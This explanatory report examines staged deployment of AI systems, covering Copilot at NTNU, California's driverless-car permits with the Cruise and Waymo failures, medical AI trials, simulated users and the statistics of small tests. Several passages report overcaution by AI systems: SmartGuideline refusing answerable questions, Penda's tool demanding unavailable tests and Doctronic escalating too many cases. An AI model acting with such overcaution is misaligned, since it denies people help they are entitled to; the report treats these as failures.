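Datatilsynet endorsed NTNU's findings but not its legal assessment. The GDPR requires an organisation to assess the risks before it uses personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. NTNU had written one assessment for Copilot as a whole. Datatilsynet said this did not meet the requirement, because people can use Copilot for many purposes, and each purpose, or group of similar purposes, needs its own assessment.

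An employee who writes a policy report in Word may not need any personal data. With Copilot, the same task can involve emails, chats and calendar entries about colleagues, because the software searches them for relevant material. The task then raises a new data-protection issue, even if no names appear in the final text.

Datatilsynet also examined the log that Copilot keeps of each user's requests, which NTNU's administrators can search. Norwegian rules forbid employers from monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment, with some exceptions. Datatilsynet thought the ban probably covered the log, but that an exception for running the network might apply if the log's main purpose was to maintain service quality. Both are legal findings that anyone who knew how Copilot worked could have reached without a trial.

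As a result, NTNU narrowed its plans and chose to start with selected roles instead of introducing Copilot across the university, partly because its files and access rights were not in good enough order. Datatilsynet recommended that others also take small, controlled steps, use Copilot only for suitable tasks, and regularly check the quality of its output. Utah also stages deployment, but it uses numeric thresholds, whereas neither NTNU nor Datatilsynet said how few overshared files or wrong answers would justify the next step.

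NTNU's staff page, *Copilot*, promotes a separate product, Copilot Chat, as safer and more controlled than open AI services. Such chatbots don't automatically have access to an organisation's files, which avoids the oversharing problem, but they also lack the main attraction of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Microsoft 365 Copilot has changed since the trial. De Ranitz (2026) reports in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that two Dutch public-sector bodies reassessed it and found that four risks they had rated as high were now mitigated or reduced. They concluded that schools, universities and government bodies could continue to use it responsibly. De Ranitz works for Microsoft, so this is the seller's summary of the assessment. Better controls may well resolve some of NTNU's complaints, but each organisation still has to find and restrict access to files it has left open.

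## California: staged permits for driverless cars

California has let companies put self-driving cars on public roads in stages since 2014. Its programme is the oldest of the seven and has gone furthest in removing human review. The evidence so far suggests that Waymo, the largest operator, has a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. But the best-known failures came after the companies had reached the final stage, and in the most serious one a regulator waited ten days for the full video.

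### The ladder of permits

Two state agencies issue the permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing, decides whether the car may carry passengers. A company needs the DMV's permission before it can get the CPUC's.

| Step | Agency | What the company may do | Main conditions |
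|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Drive with a human ready to take over | A testing permit |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Drive with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver |
| Deployment | DMV | Operate commercially | 50,000 driverless test miles |
| Passenger pilot | CPUC | Carry passengers, but not charge them | A DMV permit, and a passenger safety plan if driverless |
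| Passenger deployment | CPUC | Charge fares | A DMV deployment permit, and a passenger safety plan if driverless |

The mileage minimums come from rules the state approved in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes these rules. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. Companies must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* covers the fare and safety-plan conditions.

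For years, the DMV required less reporting from companies once they moved from testing to deployment. According to a summary by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, a company with a testing permit had to report every crash and every time a car left self-driving mode (a disengagement). A company with a deployment permit had to report neither to the DMV. The CPUC still collected quarterly data, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, required crash reports.

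The disengagement reports weren't very informative. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) covers those from 2022 and 2023. Human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements, sometimes only out of caution, so a low count could mean that the car drove well or that the driver was less cautious. Companies gave distinct descriptions in just 4% of the reports.

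### A collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, received the first driverless pilot permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in June 2021 and the first driverless deployment permit a year later, according to the CPUC. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC (2023) allowed Cruise and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

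Less than eight weeks later, on the night of 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing 5th Street at Market Street and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out what its car had done, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the CPUC, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

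The woman landed about 0.8 seconds before the Cruise car struck her at nearly 19 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either.

The technical failure was the car's next movement. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or pulled it over out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact was. The collision system relied on laser sensors, which could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

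The car had no need to pull over because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. It eventually stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which triggered a fault mode. The software never identified the person under the car. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have felt an impact and checked before driving on.

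Cruise had driven more than five million miles before this collision with no earlier pedestrian injury, but that record was weak evidence about such a rare fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one in five million miles would be 5–39%. Over the 50,000 miles that California now requires at each stage, it would be at most 0.5%.

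Simulation helped Cruise's engineers only after the October 2023 collision, once they knew what to look for. They spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar collisions to find out when the fault could recur. To find the fault in simulation before the collision, they would have had to think of testing a person lying in front of the car with one leg in the air.

### What the regulators were told

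By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise staff met the DMV, NHTSA and city officials that day and did not mention the dragging in any of the meetings. They planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

Accounts differ on what the DMV saw. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had more likely tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection, but could not establish which version the company had used. In the one meeting where the video played properly, city officials noticed the dragging and asked about it.

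NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours of the crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it filed one day and ten days after the crash. The DMV got the full video on 13 October, and the CPUC got a full account on 19 October. Cruise says the CPUC had turned down an offer to see the video on the first day.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits after finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could fix the safety problem with software. It recalled 950 units of its driving system and wrote an update that would have kept the car still. It could also keep testing with safety drivers, so the suspension returned it to the first permit stage.

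The later fines were all for the reporting failure:

- The CPUC imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024).
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise had not fully reported the crash, as Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reported.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which they can still take Cruise to court if it breaks the terms. U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* gives the details.

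The criminal case also casts doubt on Cruise's own inquiry. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that ran the inquiry, said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regilators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Later that year, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Stanford CIS (2024) had already warned that Quinn Emanuel was still reviewing documents and might change its findings. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

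### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, began driving past such buses after stopping or slowing down. California's permits don't cover either city, but the fault was in software that Waymo used across its driverless fleet.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Together, the feature and the change could cause a car waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off while the lights were still flashing.

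Waymo's driving system had passed 100 million miles in July, according to NHTSA's letter as quoted by Government Technology. Those miles were all driven before the August release. Most of the software presumably stayed the same, so the earlier record was still partly relevant, but it couldn't show how an old feature would work with a new prediction method. The recall report doesn't describe how Waymo had tested the release around school buses.

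The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

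Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had announced software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but the company declined. In December, Waymo tested its software with the district's buses, which it could have done before the August release. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

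At least one of the January violations had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and, as designed, sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.

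Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo says its cars are safer than humans around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), and incidents like this make the claim plausible. Confirming it would require comparing the violations per bus encountered for Waymo's cars and human drivers.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 2,895 cars under review, with 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin figure is lower than the district's January count, so the two must cover different periods or use different definitions. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA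 ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stalled at junctions, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

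Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that the assistants fell behind.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the assistants can answer 150 requests a minute and normally get 30. If a blackout raises that to 400, the backlog after ten minutes is 2,500 requests, and a car that asks then will wait about 17 minutes. The waiting cars together block the streets, even though each one is behaving cautiously.

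To find this problem in advance, Waymo would have needed to simulate its whole fleet together with the staff who answer the cars' requests for help. Ordinary driving would not have revealed it, because signals usually fail one junction at a time. A simulation of a single car at a dark junction would probably have shown the car asking for help and then crossing safely. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. Its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could proceed more decisively, and to improve its emergency plans.

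Waymo had two more recalls in 2026, one for cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads and the other for cars that could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA letters, the company restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a fix for the first fault, and restricted freeway driving because of the second. Being able to go back a step like this is one of the better features of staged deployment, provided that someone notices the fault.

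### The crash record

The strongest evidence in Waymo's favour is a peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same places, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

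These differences are too large to dismiss, but the study has limits. Waymo employees wrote it. Human drivers don't report every minor crash to the police, so the researchers adjusted the human figures to account for unreported crashes. The study also covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over the distance studied.

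The data also end before the August 2025 release, and a crash rate leaves out some important failures. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, but the fault involved breaking the law around children, which no regulator would accept. A car stalled at a junction can also delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

### The new rules

The CPUC has tightened its reporting requirements so that operators must now describe incidents trip by trip, including citations and stoppages as well as collisions, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. The federal government loosened its requirements in June 2025, when NHTSA extended its deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day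 but filed the required report on 28 January.

The DMV's April 2026 rules address several of the earlier problems. Companies must report system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking and miles driven. Such reports would have given the DMV a count of the cars stalled in the power cut. Remote assistants must meet training and qualification standards. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet, and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without suspending its permit.

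Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices give the state some information that doesn't come from the company.

The new 50,000-mile minimum is the least convincing change. Cruise and Waymo had each driven many times that distance before their failures. In the three months to May 2024, driverless cars in the CPUC's programmes covered more than two million miles, or 50,000 miles in just over two days. The minimum will keep out companies with hardly any experience, but regulators will have to rely mostly on the safety case.

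### How cars differ from software agents

Driving suits staged permits unusually well. A driverless car has one main task, and traffic law already defines many of the mistakes it can make. The car is always in a particular place, so a regulator can keep it off freeways or out of a neighbourhood, police officers can watch it, and school-bus cameras can record it. Miles and crashes are fairly easy to count, so regulators can compare companies and years.

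An AI agent that answers email, moves money and edits files has no obvious unit of activity comparable to a mile driven, and a person it harms may not find out for months.

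## Which failures appeared only in live use

Most of the failures in the seven programmes could have been found without live use. Review by a pharmacist or lawyer, or a test with a parked school bus, could have revealed most of the ones that made the news. The failures that only live use could reveal had more to do with people than with software. For example, patients gave up halfway, and a company kept quiet after an accident.

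The failures below are sorted by whether anyone could have found them before release, using recorded data, a workshop, a simulation or an attack test, in which specialists try to make the system misbehave. A failure doesn't count as appearing only in live use just because real use revealed it first.

| Verdict | Failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Found before live use | Several risky drugs on Doctronic's proposed list | Clinical experts removed them before launch |
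| | SmartGuideline refused questions it could have answered | Doctors' test questions showed it |
| | A Hong Kong bank's own product names confused its model | The bank noticed during development |
| | NAV might lack a legal basis for training its model | Lawyers settled this on paper |
| Findable earlier but missed | Flecainide stayed on Doctronic's list | Anyone with the right training could read the list |
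| | Doctronic's terms ruled out malpractice claims | The terms were public |
| | Too many staff could open sensitive files at NTNU | An administrator can list who has access |
| | Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses | Waymo later tested its software with real buses |
| | Waymo's cars stalled in a power cut | A simulation of the fleet and its remote assistants could show the backlog |
| | A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian | A simulation could reproduce it, if someone thought of the situation |
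| Seen only in live use | Most requests to Doctronic did not end in an AI renewal | Only real patients can give up |
| | Checking Copilot's work sometimes took longer than doing the task | It depends on staff doing their own work |
| | Cruise's staff did not tell regulators about the dragging | It took a real accident with a permit at stake |
| No verdict possible | Doctronic's system escalated too many cases | Nobody published a test on renewals from before launch |
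| | X-ray readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more over time | The interim results don't show how many wrong answers they accepted |

The FCA has published nothing from AI Live Testing that could go in the table, and Singapore's companies kept their scores private. An outside attack test found possible weaknesses in Doctronic's system, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did not say whether the test took place before or after launch.

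### Information the system lacked

The most serious criticism of Utah's pilot is that the AI doesn't see the patient's file at the doctor's practice. The critics identified this by reading how the system works, without needing any live cases. A few doctors in a workshop could have listed the information the AI might lack, such as a recent pregnancy or an allergic reaction that a clinic recorded after one dose.

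Live use can show how often those gaps matter, because that depends on which patients use the service. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded that nobody can yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because the people who choose the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. A missing kidney result will rarely do harm if most of them are healthy thirty-year-olds who want contraceptives, but it could matter every week if many are seventy and take six drugs.

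Early evidence points to the second kind of customer. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second prescription, and sometimes a third. He gave no numbers, and said the system checks for drug interactions at every renewal. Still, old prescription records could not have shown how people would use a $4 website.

### What people ask for and leave out

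An AI system that can give the right answer may still fail because the user leaves out a symptom or ignores the advice. The best evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical cases. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

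Three groups could consult an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

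The people with an LLM did no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of the conversations, well below their score when they had the whole case. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Even when a model suggested the right condition, participants often failed to pick it. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at choosing between them.

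The models also contributed to the problem. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One model reply recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

These were 2024 models, and current ones are much stronger, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. A better model could ask better questions, but it still can't use a symptom that nobody mentions. Doctronic's system has an advantage because it interviews the patient, whereas the participants in Bean and colleagues' study decided for themselves what to type.

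The study was also not a live test, because its participants were paid £2.25 each to pretend to be ill and no patient was at risk. Any company could run such a trial before release and find this kind of failure then. But recorded data and exam questions won't reveal it. Bean and colleagues found that a model could score above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching case.

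### How Penda's clinicians came to act on the alerts

Trained professionals can also fail to act on good advice, and a study in Kenya suggests that this is hard to discover without live use. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an LLM to read the patient's record while the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but can still ignore it.

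*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it in shadow mode for the others. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits.

The first month was an induction period, when clinicians had training at the start but nobody pressed them to use the tool. From March, Penda coached them, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their responses to red warnings compared with their peers'.

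| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The shadow data help explain the difference. At first, red warnings remained unresolved in 35–40% of visits whether or not the clinician could see them, so seeing the warnings had little effect. After the coaching, the share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it.

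The coaching may not account for the whole improvement, because Penda also adjusted the software's warnings and rewrote slow code during the first month. The estimates for treatment errors are also very uncertain. The first month's result is compatible with anything from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction, and the later one with a reduction of 7–18%. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Patients of clinicians with the tool were slightly less likely to say that they still felt unwell (3.8% against 4.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

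Even so, the strongest candidate for a failure that only live use reveals is clinicians ignoring correct warnings. Penda had audited 100 outputs of an earlier version and rated 85 good or outstanding and none unsafe. Testing the outputs alone would have missed the main problem, which was that clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored its correct advice.

Other faults in the Kenyan rollout needed no patients. The tool became slow when many clinicians used it at once, which Penda noticed only by watching them work. Engineers could have found this by sending it a few thousand artificial requests. (Bean and colleagues' models also timed out during their experiment, and they had to replace 98 participants.)

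Live results can also mislead. Penda's patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after getting an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than after getting only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because many had come for a medicine and were satisfied to get one. The fact that customers return to Doctronic is therefore weak evidence that its renewals are right.

Several years earlier, Google studied the use of AI to detect diabetic eye disease at eleven clinics in Thailand by observing and interviewing nurses. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that social and environmental conditions affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. In another Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the software was 94.7% accurate on sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients,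 with specialists also reading every image as a safeguard. That accuracy rate doesn't measure the effort needed to get a usable photograph, so the two findings are compatible. The second study's 31.5% referral rate doesn't isolate that problem either, because it combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images.

### Reviewers who disagree, and excess caution

Utah learned during its pilot that physicians often disagree about borderline renewals, but it could have measured this beforehand by having two doctors review the same past requests. In a similar test by Korom and colleagues, two physicians independently rated written records from 1,387 of the visits, after training and with worked examples for every score. Their agreement on whether a treatment error had occurred was only 0.22 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

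About half of the visits contained a treatment error according to the raters, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.22 means that they covered 22% of the distance from there to full agreement:

0.50 + 0.22 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.61

The physicians therefore agreed in roughly 61% of visits. Before testing begins, any regulator that plans to compare an AI system with a single doctor's opinion should know how often its own reviewers agree with each other.

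Excess caution is harder to classify. Penda's tests before launch showed that the tool gave red warnings for gaps in a patient's history that a busy clinic could never fill, and the team relaxed the threshold. Live use then produced complaints that the tool asked for tests the clinics didn't offer. Two or three of the clinicians would surely have pointed this out in a workshop before launch. Doctronic's overcautious escalations may be different, because they depend partly on what patients tell the chatbot, which old records don't contain.

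The extra time that caution takes is easier to measure in live use. Penda's clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it. The extra time went mostly into visits with many alerts, where it seems to have prevented errors. But a clinic with a full waiting room has to decide whether to see fewer people, which would never come up in a trial on invented patients.

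### Unusual events

The right test is easy to describe after an accident, so some failures that were "findable earlier" deserve much more blame than others. School buses stop on American streets every weekday, so testing around them after a major software change was an obvious step. Citywide power cuts are less common, but emergency planners could have suggested testing for one.

It is doubtful whether simulation could have revealed the failure in Cruise's accident before live use, because the engineers learned what to simulate only afterwards. Someone could have found the wrong lane edge in the car's map more simply, by comparing the map with the street.

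For finding failures, live use has one advantage over simulation, because it produces situations nobody has imagined. But a rare event may not occur during a short trial, and when it does, the test has already hurt someone. Companies can at least use each surprise to look for related failures. After a remote assistant made a mistake about one school bus, Waymo could have shown all its assistants recordings of other buses and counted their errors.

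### Who answers when something goes wrong

Some gaps in responsibility are visible on paper, such as the open question of who would pay for a wrong renewal in Utah.

Other gaps become visible only when an investigator asks a simple question that nobody can answer. During Penda's first month with AI Consult, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had issued several red warnings recommending that the clinician recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably and the software did not record whether anyone had acknowledged them. A workshop could have found this gap by working through a hypothetical death and asking what evidence the clinic would have the next day.

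By contrast, regulators learned only from a real injury that Cruise would stay silent about the dragging. A rehearsal can show whether employees know whom to call and which video to send, but not whether they will volunteer the worst fact about an accident when their company may lose its permit.

### Could simulated users replace real ones?

Many of these failures could have been found before release, which raises the question of whether better early tests could replace live ones. The most promising early tests use simulated users, which are LLMs that play customers or patients. These tests are cheap, can be run as often as needed, and put no real people at risk. Singapore and Korea used a simulated user to expose data leaks by office agents.

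But developers have relied on simulated users more than they have checked them against real people. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) noted in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* that the two had rarely been compared directly in interactive settings. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same AI agent 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, such as booking a flight to Seattle.

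The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people and 22.2% with the simulator that produced the highest score, so tests with that simulator missed about four in ten of the failures.

Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% when people did. A simulator might open with a full name, email address and order number, while a person writes that they need help with a return. People also complained when the agent got something wrong, whereas simulators tended to politely try another approach.

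Simulated patients were no better at predicting Bean and colleagues' results. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. They were also oddly uniform, choosing the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none for 26 of 30 combinations of model and case. Cases that were easy for them were only slightly more likely to be easy for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. So a company couldn't estimate how people would do by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated score, or use that score to identify which cases need more work.

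Simulators will probably improve. More capable models resembled people more closely within OpenAI's GPT series, though not reliably in other families. But fixing the known differences is not simple. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some habits improved, but its overall resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The benchmark's automatic check also often disagreed with people about whether a conversation had succeeded. The check compares the final database with the expected one. People considered 71% of the conversations that failed it successful, and 33% of those that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. Even with perfectly simulated customers, a company would get the wrong score if the check measured the wrong thing.

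Zhou and colleagues sensibly recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks. For most products, paid volunteers could do this before release and catch many of the misunderstandings that now appear in public use. But volunteers are paid to finish the conversation, so they can't show how many real customers would give up. They also don't risk losing a prescription by admitting to a side effect, as a real patient might.

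## How much a small supervised test can show

Even a test on real patients gives little evidence about rare harm if it covers only a few hundred of them. Utah's plans for AI prescription renewals cut back doctors' review after 250 cases and again after 1,250. Those numbers are enough to expose common faults, but a system could pass both stages and still seriously harm one patient in 500. A larger trial would reduce that uncertainty, but not if reviewers defer to the AI or companies publish only their good results.

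### What a clean record proves

Suppose every renewal has the same chance *p* of causing serious harm, and harm to one patient doesn't change the chance of harm to the next. The chance of completing *n* renewals without serious harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When a test of *n* cases records no harm, statisticians usually ask how high the rate of harm, *p*, could be before the chance of such a result fell below 5%, the conventional threshold. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

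| Renewals with no serious harm | 95% upper bound | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. At that pace, 30,000 would take more than 37 years.

One in 10,000 may be too strict a target for vitamin D and too lax for a blood thinner. A more useful standard would be the rate of harm from ordinary doctors' renewals, but showing that an AI meets it is also hard. Suppose doctors' renewals seriously harm one patient in 1,000, and the state wants evidence that the AI is less than twice as dangerous. By the rule of three, it needs 1,500 cases without serious harm. But an AI as safe as the doctors would have only a 22% chance of achieving that, so an acceptable system would usually fail. A fair test would have to allow a few harms and include many more patients.

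### Where the assumptions fail

Utah's cases are not fully independent. Doctronic says many patients soon return for a second or third prescription, and three renewals for someone with undiagnosed kidney disease are closer to one case than three. Doctronic's contract avoids this problem by counting patients, but Legion Health's contract counts requests.

The risk also varies by drug. If 250 patients were spread evenly over the nine drug classes on Doctronic's list, each class would have about 28, and finding no harm in 28 cases is compatible with a harm rate of 10%. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the threshold as 250 renewals in each class. If that is right, finding no harm would put the upper bound on the harm rate at 1.2% for every class.

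The rule of three also works only if someone notices every harm. David Nau, a professor of pharmacy administration, pointed out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that a patient's usual prescriber wouldn't know about an AI renewal without looking for it. If only one harm in five reached the state, 1,250 cases with no reported harm would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the harm rate, the same as 250 cases with perfect reporting.

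A bigger problem is that when physicians review the AI's decisions before they take effect, a clean record doesn't put an upper limit on the harm the AI would do alone. The only evidence of how it would perform alone is how often physicians disagree with it, so requiring a minimum rate of agreement makes some sense.

### Legion Health's pass marks

Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, signed Utah's second prescription-renewal agreement in mid-March 2026. Its AI may renew depression and anxiety drugs for stable patients at the same dose. The company planned to launch by the end of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*), so nobody had tried the pass marks by early December.

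The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out the stages in its summary of the agreement. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. Physicians then review the next 1,000 requests afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, reviewers check a random 5–10% each month, as Pennic (2026), in *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform*, reports. (TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) refers to a "Utah-licensed clinician" in the first stage, which might include a nurse practitioner.)

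More than 98% of 250 means at least 246 agreements, so Legion can afford four disagreements. In the second stage it can afford nine. Luck matters a good deal with such small allowances. If the reviewer has the same chance *d* of disagreeing with each request, the chance of passing the first stage is the sum, for *k* from 0 to 4, of

C(250, *k*) × *d*ᵏ × (1 − *d*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 250 requests are the disputed ones. The second stage works the same way with 1,000 requests and *k* from 0 to 9.

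| True agreement rate | Passes first stage | Passes second stage | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 12.8% | Under 0.01% | Almost never |
| 98% | 43.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 45.7% | 40.8% |
| 99.5% | 99.1% | 96.9% | 96.0% |

The second stage is demanding enough that even a system with a true rate of 99% would fail it more often than not. But patients lose the protection of prior review after the first stage, which is a much weaker test. A system with a true rate of 98%, just short of the standard, would pass it 44% of the time. It would then almost certainly fail the second stage, but by the end of that stage about 20 renewals that a physician disputed would already have gone to pharmacies. Utah could avoid this by keeping prior review for all 1,250 requests.

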